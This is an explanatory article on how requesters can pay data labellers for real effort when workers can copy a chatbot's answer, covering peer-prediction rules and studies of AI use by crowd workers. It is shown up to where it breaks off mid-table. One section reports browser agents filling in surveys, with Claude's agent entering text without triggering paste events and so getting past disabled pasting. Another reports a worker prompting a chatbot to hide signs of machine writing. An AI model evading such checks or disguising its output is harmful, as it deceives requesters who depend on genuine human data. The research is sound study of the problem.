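# Getting real effort from paid labellers who can copy a language model

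## What the requester buys and what the worker can submit instead

In data labelling, people are paid to attach judgements to examples so that a machine-learning system can learn from them. The judgement may be a category (this comment is toxic), a score, or a choice between two chatbot answers to the same question. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, buy many of these judgements, often through suppliers that recruit and pay the workers. One supplier, Mercor, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from AI model developers, and pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to the contractors who do the work (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for lawyers (PYMNTS, 2026, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*).

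The requester, who buys the labels, wants the worker's own judgement. A worker can now paste the question into a language model and submit its answer, and some do. Copying takes almost no effort, and the resulting label looks like any other. The requester therefore needs a payment rule under which workers earn more by judging for themselves than by copying.

### From comparisons to a trained model

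Many of these labels are used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps. First, workers rank alternative answers from a language model. If several workers ranked the same answers, the developer merges their rankings, for instance by majority. A second model, the reward model, then learns from the rankings to score any answer. Finally, the developer uses a kind of automated trial and error to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

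The step from rankings to scores usually rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, sets out for economists:

Pr(worker prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two answers' scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. If they differ by 2, workers are expected to pick the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the workers' recorded choices as likely as possible. The formula has no term for effort, so a choice made in two seconds affects the scores as much as one that took five minutes.

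Some bad labels end up in published data. In *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs*, Liu (2023) found that a conversation with instructions for a Molotov cocktail had the mildest harm rating in alignment data published by Anthropic. A developer training on the data would therefore have treated it as a good example. Nobody can tell from the data whether the labeller was careless or made an honest mistake.

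RLHF is no longer the only way to train a language model after its initial training on text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also lists fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics and code where a program can check the result. This makes the incentive problem worse. Developers need human judgements less where a program can check the answer, so the judgements they still buy are largely the ones that are hardest to check.

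### Why the requester cannot see the effort

A program can test whether code compiles and prints the right output. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a report on professionals who train AI systems, points out that no comparable test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy. AI companies have responded by paying specialists to write long lists of criteria for good work. The criteria narrow what has to be judged, but somebody still has to read the answer and apply them.

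In some labelling work it is not clear what a correct answer would be. Coyne distinguishes several roles that a labeller may play. She may be standing in for the developer's own staff, in which case the right answer is whatever they would have said, and they can test her against their own labels. She may be giving evidence about a fact, or about what some community thinks. Or she may belong to a representative group with the standing to decide how the system should behave, in which case there is no outside standard to check her answers against. Coyne argues that measuring agreement between workers makes sense when they are all tracking one standard, but not when the aim is to record how a population differs.

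OpenAI and Anthropic handled this differently in 2022. For InstructGPT, OpenAI said outright that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences, and it used 75% agreement with those researchers as a soft cut-off when selecting labellers. Anthropic banned a few workers for very poor data but did not filter the rest by agreement, hoping that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. A selection test like OpenAI's shows what a worker can do when she takes it, but she may start copying from a language model afterwards.

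Disagreement among workers is a poor clue to effort for a related reason. Liu imagines six independent reviewers of one answer, where four call it toxic and two do not, and proposes keeping the split as information by treating the answer as 67% likely to be toxic. But the same split could occur if two of the six pressed buttons at random.

The obvious technical fixes do not solve the problem for this kind of work either. Software that detects machine-written text looks for statistical patterns in the wording, so it cannot assess a label that is just the letter A. Some employers monitor the worker's computer instead. One of the people in 凤凰网's report had to install monitoring software before she could start. Such software can log activity on the computer, but not whether she thought about the question or had a chatbot open on a phone next to her.

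Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party pays another for something the payer cannot observe. *Users as Annotators* (2025) calls the branch that deals with labelling "annotation mechanism design", which aims to make self-interested labellers act in line with the requester's objectives.

### Two signals and one report

The model that the rest of the analysis needs comes from Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. A requester has a batch of questions, all drawn independently from the same source. Each worker answers several of them, and more than one worker answers each question. For any one question the model has these parts:

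- Y is the truth, one of a fixed set of possible labels.
- Xᵢ is worker i's high-effort signal, her best judgement of Y after careful thought.
- Zᵢ is worker i's cheap signal, an answer that she can get at almost no cost. Here it is the output of a language model that she consults.
- Z, with no index, is the requester's model sample, the answer that the requester gets when she puts the question to a language model herself. She may or may not be using the same language model as the worker.
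- Rᵢ is the report, the label that the worker submits.

The worker chooses a rule θᵢ that turns her two signals into a report, possibly with some randomness:

Rᵢ = θᵢ(Xᵢ, Zᵢ)

The requester sees the reports and her own sample Z, but never Y, Xᵢ or Zᵢ. Zhang and colleagues note that without Y or further assumptions, she cannot tell real judgement from the low-effort signal. They also confine their model to tasks where human judgement is still the gold standard, and their leading case is ranking chatbot answers by personal preference. In that case, Y has to mean something like the view that careful people's judgements have in common. That reading fits Coyne's first two roles well enough but fits the third badly, because a worker with authority to decide is not estimating anything.

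Zhang and colleagues leave the cost of effort implicit, but we need to state it to predict what a worker will do for a given payment. Let c be the worker's cost of obtaining one high-effort signal, and eᵢ the share of questions on which she obtains one. Her net gain per question is then her expected pay minus c·eᵢ.

One assumption about causes does most of the work. A careful worker and a language model are related only through the truth. In symbols, once Y is fixed, the two signals are independent:

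Pr(Xᵢ, Zᵢ | Y) = Pr(Xᵢ | Y) · Pr(Zᵢ | Y)

The formal model assumes that, if the truth is A, the chance that the worker and the language model both say B is the product of their separate error rates. It does not assume this for two low-effort signals, Zᵢ and Zⱼ, whose errors are probably correlated because two workers may well consult the same language model, or different ones trained on similar data.

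Liu cites earlier research suggesting that people and machines make different kinds of error, which gives some support to the first half of this assumption. But some questions are hard for everyone, and a long, fluent, wrong answer can fool both a careful reader and a language model. When that happens, the two signals share mistakes, and the requester has a harder time separating them than Liu's model implies.

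### What a worker can do

Most of what a worker might do with her two signals falls under one of six strategies.

| Strategy | What she reports | Questions that cost her effort |
|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | Xᵢ | all |
| Copy | Zᵢ | none |
| Guess | a label drawn at random | none |
| Give the commonest label | the same label every time | none |
| Mix across questions | Xᵢ on some, an effortless label on the rest | some |
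| Blend on one question | a combination of Xᵢ and Zᵢ | all |

Always giving the most common label is a risk to the requester because it can produce high accuracy. If only 5% of the messages in a batch are toxic, a worker who marks every one "not toxic" is right 95% of the time without reading any.

Mixing across questions is probably the most realistic form of cheating. Zhang and colleagues define a naive strategy as one in which the worker reports Xᵢ with some probability p below 1 and otherwise submits a fallback report that doesn't use Xᵢ. Pure copying is the case p = 0. They call the fallback "uninformative", which is slightly misleading, because the requester can learn a good deal about Y from a copied label, though nothing about what this worker thinks.

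虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an account of the Chinese data trade, describes an order worth 5 million yuan that passed down a chain of subcontractors until the price was 1.5 to 3 yuan an item (roughly 22 to 44 US cents). The first 5% of the items got careful labels and the other 95% were padding. This is close to a naive strategy with p = 0.05, except that the carefully labelled items were all at the front, where a buyer who checks only the first few would see them, rather than scattered at random.

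Unlike the other strategies, blending saves no effort. The worker forms her own judgement, looks at the language model's answer as well, and reports some function of the two. In Zhang and colleagues' example, she says "yes" if either signal is "yes". Someone who screens answers for harm follows the same rule if she flags an answer whenever her own judgement or the language model's output indicates a problem, and she may think of this as diligence. Zhang and colleagues regard such strategies as complex, impractical and nearer to malice than to laziness, which seems too quick. The screener's reports are still not Xᵢ, and a payment rule that is safe only against naive strategies gives no guarantee about her.

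### Expected score, equilibrium and mutual information

Three ideas are needed to judge a payment rule. The expected score is the average that a worker would earn over very many questions, given how she and the others behave. If the rule pays s for a pair of reports on the same question, then

Sᵢ = Σ Pr(xᵢ, xⱼ, zᵢ, zⱼ) · s(θᵢ(xᵢ, zᵢ), θⱼ(xⱼ, zⱼ))

where the sum runs over every combination of signals that workers i and j might receive.

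An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each worker, from which nobody gains by departing alone. Write Uᵢ for expected pay minus the cost of effort, and θ₋ᵢ for what everyone else does:

Uᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) for every worker i and every alternative θ′ᵢ

A payment rule can have several equilibria, some of which may be bad for the requester. An equilibrium where everyone works honestly doesn't help her much if there is another where everyone copies and the workers are paid better.

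Mutual information measures how much one report tells you about another. Zhang and colleagues use a version that compares how often two labels occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

I(Rᵢ; Rⱼ) = Σ |Pr(a, b) − Pr(a) · Pr(b)|

The sum runs over all pairs of labels a and b. If two workers guess independently, every term is zero, and so is the total. If there are two equally common labels and the workers' reports always match, the total is 1. If both workers write A on every question, they always agree, but the total is zero because knowing one report adds nothing to what you already knew. Mutual information is an attractive basis for pay because a worker cannot raise it by adding noise to her reports. But she may be able to raise it by switching to a signal that her peers also have.

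### What the language model changed

Older work on paying for labels assumed that a worker's only informative signal came from high effort. Without that effort, she could submit only a guess or a constant label. A guess has zero mutual information with the truth and with other workers' reports, so a requester could hope to expose a guesser by comparing her labels with almost any others.

A copied label is right more often than chance, so it tends to match both the truth and the labels of careful workers. It also tends to match the labels of everyone else who copies, including on questions the language model gets wrong. Theorists had already worried that workers might coordinate on some feature of the question that takes little effort to spot, but the workers first had to settle on one. Now they can coordinate without any contact, just by using the same chatbot.

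When a worker copies a language model's label, the requester pays for something she could have had without the worker. Developers who want a language model's judgement often ask for it directly. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model does the ranking, and Coyne reports that early studies found this about as good on benchmarks as using human feedback, and much cheaper. A requester who still pays people is paying for whatever Xᵢ contains that Z lacks, and a copied label doesn't give her that. Whether this does harm depends on what she wants the labels for.

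### A running example

An invented example with round numbers lets us compare payment rules. Each question has two possible labels, A and B, which are equally likely to be correct. A careful worker is right 80% of the time, and careful workers make errors independently of one another and of the language model. Careful work costs the worker 3 cents a label, while copying and guessing cost nothing.

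Everyone who copies uses the same language model. It has one fixed opinion on each question, meaning the answer that it gives nearly every time, and that opinion is right on 75% of questions. Any single sample returns the opinion 98% of the time and the other label 2% of the time, independently of other samples. A copied label is therefore right when the opinion is right and the sample returns it, or when the opinion is wrong and the sample happens to depart from it:

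0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.74

A copier is right 74% of the time, compared with 80% for a careful worker, and saves 3 cents per label. The requester's own sample, Z, comes from the same language model and is also right 74% of the time.

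## How often paid workers use language models

A worker in the running example saves 3 cents on every label she copies. Since 2023, researchers have tried to find out how many real workers copy language models. Nearly all have studied written answers, such as summaries or survey replies, because they can examine the text for signs of copying.

### Summaries in 2023

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made an early estimate of how often workers use language models on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Around 1 June 2023, they paid workers $1 each to summarize the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words, and collected 46 summaries from 44 people.

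They then trained a text classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to tell human writing from machine writing. The human examples came from workers who had done the same task before ChatGPT existed. ChatGPT wrote the machine examples from the same instructions the workers had received. The classifier was right on 99% of the texts held back for testing. GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, did much worse, recognising only six of ten summaries that the researchers had generated themselves.

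The classifier gives each new summary a probability of being machine-written, so the estimate depends on the cutoff. At a cutoff of 50%, 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) count as machine-written, and at 98%, 15 do (33%). People usually quote the result as "33 to 46%", a range that reflects the two cutoffs rather than the margin of error. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence intervals for the two figures together span 20% to 61%.

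As a separate check, a script on the page logged every key press and paste. At the stricter threshold, the classifier flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed from start to finish, and 15 of the 41 that involved pasting. Pasting alone is weak evidence of language model use, since many workers had pasted in pieces of the original abstract.

A few weeks later, the same three researchers repeated the task on Prolific, a platform built for academic studies, with colleagues from Prolific and Microsoft. *Communications of the ACM* published the results as *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*. Among 161 workers who had no instructions about AI, an estimated 33% to 35% used a language model, depending on the method for converting the classifier's probabilities into a rate. In a second round, the estimate for workers under the same conditions was 27.6%.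 Of the 31 workers who had almost certainly used ChatGPT, because they finished impossibly fast or pasted in stray text from its web page, only 11 admitted it.

The copied summaries kept 40% of the keywords that carried the abstract's essential information, compared with 31% for the human ones, so a requester who looked only at quality would have preferred them. They were also much more alike, scoring 46% on a measure of sameness, compared with 27% for human summaries. This fits the assumption that the low-effort signals of two workers, Zᵢ and Zⱼ, are correlated. Sameness can itself be harmful when a developer trains a model on such answers.

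The researchers chose summarising because it is laborious for people and easy for language models. Prolific workers may have been less tempted to use a model for other tasks, so a rate of one third is probably near the top of their range in 2023.

### Surveys in 2025 and 2026

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in the United States about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. The survey had both written and multiple-choice questions, and the basic version took about five minutes and paid $1.25. They used paste logs rather than a classifier to detect AI use. They flagged anyone who had copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, and anyone who had pasted something for every written answer. One participant's pasted text included "Ask ChatGPT", a pop-up label from ChatGPT's own page, which they deleted before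 submitting. Xu and Malkin also counted people who admitted at the end of the survey that they had used AI.

On Prolific, 4 of 50 participants (8%) were flagged. On Mechanical Turk, with the same questions and entry requirements, 41 of 49 (84%) were flagged. Doubling the length of the survey made no detectable difference on Prolific.

The Mechanical Turk figure may overstate how many separate people copied from a language model. About 41% of the participants there connected from closely related internet addresses, and none of the Prolific participants did, which suggests somebody was running several accounts.

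Another recent measurement is far lower. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a preprint led by Andrew Gordon, a Prolific researcher who had also worked on the 2023 study. Gordon and colleagues ran about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies through a detection tool built by Prolific, which flagged fewer than 1%. It flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. In an earlier trial, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and none of the 124 completed by people.

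Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that AI can complete surveys undetected, pointed out that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and has not let outsiders test the tool. This is a serious objection, but Xu and Malkin's logs also show a far lower rate on Prolific than on Mechanical Turk.

The gap between 16% and 84% on the same platform is probably due largely to what each team counted. Gordon's trial used surveys that AI systems had filled in, while Xu and Malkin looked for people who paste in some of their answers. Gordon thinks the responses flagged on Mechanical Turk came mostly from old-fashioned scripted bots, because the responses were poor and chatbots did very well on the same questions.

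The fall on Prolific from about a third in 2023 to 8% in 2025 doesn't show that copying has declined, because the task and detection method were both different.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers they believed a language model had written. That is a share of researchers, so it doesn't measure how many workers copy, and people with a bad experience were probably more likely to respond. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

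Of the 44 researchers, 28 mentioned a machine-like style as a sign of language model use, 28 mentioned unusually quick work, and only five had used detection software. Twenty-five discarded the suspect answers, while six kept them in the data with no special treatment. Seventeen rejected workers' submissions, 17 blocked workers from further work, seven withheld payment, and 13 took no action against workers.

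### A click leaves little to detect

Speed is a less reliable sign of language model use than those 28 researchers assumed. In the 2023 study on Prolific, workers who admitted using ChatGPT finished about 22% sooner. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using a model took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, though a difference of that size could be chance.

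Switching to another browser tab is no better an indicator. A rule based only on tab switches classified 80% of Xu and Malkin's participants correctly, but 77% of them were not under suspicion, so calling everyone honest would have been almost as accurate. The number of mouse clicks was nearly the same for suspected and unsuspected participants.

All of these methods use at least some text from the worker. When she only clicks A or B, a classifier has no wording to analyse and she has nothing to paste. She still has to show the chatbot the question. Copying two long answers off the page would leave a trace in the log, but a screenshot or a phone photo would not. Xu and Malkin catch people who use screenshots only because those people then paste the chatbot's reply into the form, which a worker clicking A or B doesn't need to do. The requester is left with timing, tab switches and the labels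 themselves, which can reveal copying if there are enough labels to compare.

The rate of copying for comparison labels is largely unmeasured. The 2023 studies predicted that workers would soon start using language models for multiple-choice questions, if they were not doing so already.

Xu and Malkin's survey provides weak evidence that people who use a language model for writing don't always use one for multiple-choice questions. It included a multiple-choice question that tested whether participants had understood a paragraph. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly when the researchers tried them, but only 67% of the suspected copiers did, compared with 91% of everyone else. Xu and Malkin think the suspected copiers may have used a language model for the writing and clicked through the multiple choice without paying attention. That would make sense, because clicking at random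 is easier than asking a chatbot, and the researchers paid everyone regardless. However, 41 of the 46 suspected copiers in this comparison came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific, so the gap may only reflect who works on each platform.

Workers may copy a language model less often for comparisons than for written answers if clicking at random is an easier way to cheat. This only applies when requesters don't check the labels. Once requesters reject workers whose labels are often wrong, guessing becomes risky, and copying a language model's answer is the easiest way to look competent.

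### Contractors who train commercial models

The evidence on people who rate chatbot answers for AI companies consists of internal documents and interviews. According to Benja (2026), in *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI*, a *New Scientist* investigation published in July 2026 found that many people paid to train the most advanced models use chatbots such as ChatGPT for their tasks, against company rules.

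*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. Some of these projects have more than ten thousand contractors, whose work includes rating and criticising ChatGPT's responses to real users. Two of the three said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said it happened "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another shared what looked like a dismissal letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said its contracts forbid language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one.

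Other contractors review the work and are responsible for catching copiers. Their written rules forbid detection software such as GPTZero, on the ground that it is unreliable. The reviewers may not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and machine translation. They look for repetitive wording, machine-like punctuation and very fast work, and they have to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. They must not tell a suspect what gave her away, in case she learns to hide it.

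Some workers have already learned to hide their use of chatbots. In a forum thread started by Infrapink, people quote a worker called Alice, who says she tells the chatbot to avoid the usual signs of machine writing and that "only the sloppiest of users" get caught. A second worker, Bob, used AI while labelling for a platform called Outlier and was then promoted to a role that included catching others who did so. He looked for chatbots in screenshots that monitoring software took of workers' desktops at random intervals. These are second-hand quotations from anonymous people, so they cannot show how common the practice is. But Alice's trick is easy, and it would hide most of the signs that the OpenAI reviewers look for.

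Reviewers also accuse people wrongly. In 2025 *Business Insider* reported on internal documents from Scale AI, the labelling company that owns Outlier. The documents included lists of workers suspected of cheating and a list of nearly 1,000 people the company had banned by mistake.

Dismissals for AI use mostly concern written work such as critiques, where a reviewer has something to read. Cox separately interviewed a contractor for several AI companies who described avoiding the work in another way, by picking between answers at random or deliberately choosing the worst one. A reviewer looking for signs of AI would not notice either practice.

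### What bans and disabled pasting change

In the economic model, a ban or a technical obstacle raises the cost of the cheap signal. Suppose that the requester pays the same for a copied label as for an honest one. The worker then does better by working honestly than by copying if

h + (d − f) · L > c

Here h is the trouble of getting the language model's answer and entering it, and c is again the cost of careful work, 3 cents in the running example. A copied label gets the worker dismissed with probability d, and an honest label does so with probability f. L is what she would lose by being dismissed.

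If h is zero and dismissal would cost her $300 in future earnings, then d only has to exceed f by 1 in 10,000. So a ban can be a strong deterrent even when the requester catches very few people, but its strength depends on the difference between d and f. If reviewers can't tell a copied click from an honest one, d equals f and no penalty is large enough to deter copying. Mistaken bans also weaken the deterrent, because an honest worker who expects to be accused anyway has less to gain from honesty.

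The second round of the 2023 Prolific study tested both requests and obstacles on 720 workers. Some saw an indirect request to write "in your own words", and others a direct one not to use ChatGPT, with a warning that the researchers would be monitoring. The obstacles were to show the abstract as an image, so that workers could not copy its text, or to disable copying and pasting. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) give the classifier's estimate for every combination in the preprint of the study:

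| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Each cell has about 80 workers, so differences of a few points between individual cells mean little. Across the table, the direct request and both obstacles reduced use by more than chance would explain, but the indirect request did not. A direct request combined with either obstacle cut use by a little over 40%.

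The direct request also made workers less willing to admit using ChatGPT. With no obstacle in place, it cut the share who admitted it from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate of use fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. The summaries also got slightly worse, with 5.8% less of the essential vocabulary, perhaps because workers became wary of reusing the abstract's phrases.

Xu and Malkin also asked participants on Prolific to promise not to use AI. The number they flagged fell from 4 in 50 to none, which could easily be luck.

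On Mechanical Turk, the researchers disabled pasting instead. At least 27.5% of participants still seemed to have used a language model, down from 84%. But 29% now gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that called for an explanation, or "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. Another 14% sent back no keystroke data, probably because they had switched off the script that blocked pasting.

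The inequality above leaves out this response, because it compares copying only with honest work. Making copying harder doesn't make guessing any harder, and a worker who never intended to think about the question will switch to whatever is easiest. In the running example, the requester would be trading copied labels that are right 74% of the time for guesses that are right half the time. She might still gain if she checks the work, since an answer like "traffic jam" is much easier to spot than a fluent paragraph from ChatGPT. But when workers only click A or B, a single guessed label would be no easier to spot than a copied one.

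Obstacles also become less effective over time. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin tested three AI agents that can operate a web browser and fill in a survey on their own. Claude's agent entered text without triggering the browser's paste events, so it completed 18 of 30 runs with pasting disabled and 17 of 30 with pasting allowed. Perplexity's agent completed 21 runs with pasting allowed and none with it disabled. Google's Gemini refused every time, whether or not pasting was disabled.

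Asking participants not to use AI worked better on the agents than it had on people. When the survey included this request, Claude refused all 30 runs and Perplexity completed only 7. Telling an agent to avoid detection made it more likely to refuse. But a worker can avoid such a refusal by pasting in only the question.

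## Paying workers for agreeing with each other

When workers only click A or B, the requester has little besides the labels to judge their work by. She usually has no correct answers to compare them with, but she can give the same question to two workers and base their pay on how their labels relate. This method, called peer prediction, assumes that two people who think carefully will often reach the same answer, because the truth influences both of them, while two people who click at random will agree only by chance. However, workers who copy from the same chatbot will also agree.

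### Paying for a match

The simplest rule is output agreement, in which a worker earns a bonus whenever her label matches that of another randomly chosen worker who answered the same question. The 2004 ESP game used this rule to label images. *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum* (Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca, 2016) calls the game very successful.

In the running example, two careful workers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Someone who guesses while the others work matches them only 50% of the time, so honest work earns more. But if every worker writes A on every question, they always agree and collect every bonus without reading anything. A worker who sometimes wrote B would only lose matches, so always writing A is also an equilibrium, and it pays better than honest work.

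Output agreement can fail even when everyone else is honest. Suppose 5% of the messages in a batch are toxic and careful workers are right 80% of the time. Toxic messages are so rare that when a worker judges a message to be toxic, she is much more likely to be wrong than right. The chance that a second careful worker will also say "toxic" is only 30%. She will earn the bonus more often by writing "not toxic", so the rule discourages her from reporting the label the requester is looking for.

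### Paying for a good prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser solved the problem of rare labels in 2005 with the peer-prediction method. The requester turns each worker's label into a forecast of the other worker's label, by working out what a careful worker who had chosen that label should expect the other to say. The requester then pays the worker according to the forecast's score under a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster does best on average by stating her real probabilities. One such rule is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other worker's actual label.

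In the batch of messages, a worker who writes "toxic" is in effect forecasting a 30% chance that her partner will write "toxic". If she writes "not toxic", the forecast is 21%. The scores are:

| Worker's label | Partner writes "toxic" | Partner writes "not toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| "toxic" | ln 0.304 = −1.19 | ln 0.696 = −0.36 |
| "not toxic" | ln 0.208 = −1.57 | ln 0.792 = −0.23 |

A worker who has judged the message toxic can expect a score of −0.61 if she says so and −0.64 if she doesn't. The requester can widen this small gap by multiplying all the scores by the same number, and can add a constant so that nobody ends up owing money.

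To fill in this table, the requester has to know how common toxic messages are and how often workers make mistakes. Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, credit Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser with the first rule that makes honesty a strict equilibrium without checking any answers, but note that it requires full knowledge of the probabilities. A developer collecting opinions on a new kind of chatbot answer won't have that knowledge.

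Workers can also still gain by giving every message the same label. If everyone always writes "not toxic", each worker scores −0.23 per message, while honest workers average −0.53. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) cites earlier work showing that this is a general weakness of the method. Always answering "good" and always answering "bad" are both equilibria, and at least one of them pays more than honesty.

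Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, avoids the need to know the probabilities by also asking each worker to predict how the others will answer. However, its guarantees hold only with an unlimited number of workers on each question, and a requester who buys labels by the thousand can afford only a few per question.

### Subtracting agreement on different questions

Dasgupta and Ghosh found a way to make constant labels worthless without knowing the probabilities in advance. They used the fact that each worker answers many similar questions. In the simplest version of their rule, a worker gains a point if her label matches her partner's on a question they share. She loses a point if her label on a second question matches her partner's label on a third:

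score = [match on the same question] − [match on different questions]

Each bracket is 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't. Matches between labels for unrelated questions show how often the two workers would agree anyway. If both always write A, both brackets are 1 and they score zero. If they toss coins, however biased, the brackets are equal on average, so they score zero on average. Two careful workers in the running example match on 68% of shared questions and 50% of different ones, so they score 0.18 on average.

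For questions with two possible labels, Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays any worker more. The requester multiplies the score by a bonus large enough to cover the cost of effort. In the running example, a guesser has an expected score of 0 and a careful worker 0.18. Since effort costs 3 cents, any bonus above 3 / 0.18, about 17 cents per unit of score, makes careful work worthwhile as long as the others are working too.

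The proof assumes that a worker who makes no effort is right exactly half the time, but in the running example, a worker who copies the language model is right 74% of the time.

### Questions with more than two labels

Many labelling jobs use a scale, say from 1 to 5, on which two careful graders will often give neighbouring grades. A rule that rewards only exact matches gives them a reason to merge grades, for example by both writing 1 whenever they think an answer deserves a 1 or a 2. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, studied how common this problem is in 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave each other on 104 questions. Exact matching is safe if seeing one grade makes every other grade less likely from a second grader. This held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those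 with more.

Their solution, the correlated agreement mechanism, rewards pairs of labels that tend to go together, whether or not they are identical. It starts from a table called the delta matrix, with one entry for each pair of labels a and b:

Δ(a, b) = Pr(Xᵢ = a, Xⱼ = b) − Pr(Xᵢ = a) · Pr(Xⱼ = b)

The entry is positive if two careful workers give that pair of labels to the same question more often than they would by chance. The sign rule sets S(a, b) = 1 for every positive entry and 0 for the rest. On a five-point scale, a 1 and a 2 would probably count as agreement, and a 1 and a 5 would not. In the running example, Δ is 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09 for two matching labels and 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09 for two different ones. Only exact matches count in this case, so the rule is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's.

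To score two workers, the requester takes these steps:

1. She gives each worker several questions in random order, with at least one question in common and at least three in total.
2. She picks a shared question as the bonus question, and a different penalty question for each worker, without telling them which is which.
3. She pays both workers S for their two labels on the bonus question, minus S for worker i's label on her penalty question and worker j's label on his.

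The proof that honesty pays best is short. If worker i reports F(a) when her judgement is a, and worker j reports G(b) when his is b, their expected score is

Σ Δ(a, b) · S(F(a), G(b))

Since S is always 0 or 1, choosing a strategy means choosing which entries of the delta matrix to add up. Honest workers add up all the positive entries and none of the negative ones, so no other selection can give a higher total. A worker who always gives the same label adds up whole rows or columns, each of which sums to zero, so her score is zero. No strategy beats honesty, and any strategy that ignores the worker's judgement does strictly worse. Shnayder and colleagues call this property informed truthfulness.

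The requester needs only the signs of the matrix, and with enough questions she can estimate them from the reports. She splits the questions into two halves and uses the signs from each half to score the answers to the other. But if everybody copies, she will estimate how a language model's answers correlate and pay workers for reproducing that pattern.

### What the score measures

Because the rows of the delta matrix sum to zero, its positive entries add up to exactly half of the total size of all its entries. The expected score of an honest pair is therefore half the mutual information between their judgements:

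expected score = ½ Σ |Δ(a, b)| = ½ I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ)

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) built a general theory on this link in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*. They proposed paying each worker according to the mutual information between her reports and a peer's, and showed that correlated agreement and the rules of Miller, of Prelec, and of Dasgupta and Ghosh are all special cases.

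Mutual information is useful here because of the data-processing inequality. If a worker computes her report from her judgement alone, perhaps with some randomness, the report can't have more mutual information with her partner's label than the judgement had. For the version of mutual information above, this takes only a few lines to prove. Let θ(a, r) be the probability that she reports r when her judgement is a. Then

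Pr(Rᵢ = r, Xⱼ = b) − Pr(Rᵢ = r) · Pr(Xⱼ = b) = Σₐ θ(a, r) · Δ(a, b)

The absolute value of a sum is never more than the sum of the absolute values. Adding up over all r and b therefore gives

I(Rᵢ; Xⱼ) ≤ Σ |Δ(a, b)| · Σᵣ θ(a, r) = I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ)

because the probabilities θ(a, r) add up to 1 for each judgement a.

Suppose a careful worker flips one label in ten. Her accuracy drops from 80% to 74%, and her score with an honest partner drops from 0.18 to 0.144. If her partner also flips one in ten, they score 0.115.

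The proof assumes that, once you know a worker's judgement, her report gives no further information about her partner's label. This is true if her judgement is her only source of information, but not if she can also consult a language model. Kong and Schoenebeck extend their theory to cases where judging takes effort by assuming that a worker who makes no effort gets a signal unrelated to anyone else's.

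Two copiers are each right 74% of the time, as are the two workers who flip one label in ten. But the copiers score 0.46, four times the workers' score, because they also make the same mistakes. The inequality rules out gains from distorting a judgement. A copier instead replaces her judgement with a different signal, and the inequality doesn't limit how much of that signal her partner may share.

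### What copying earns

These are the scores for the running example:

| Worker and partner | Match on the same question | Match on different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| One copies, the other works honestly | 64.4% | 50% | 0.144 |
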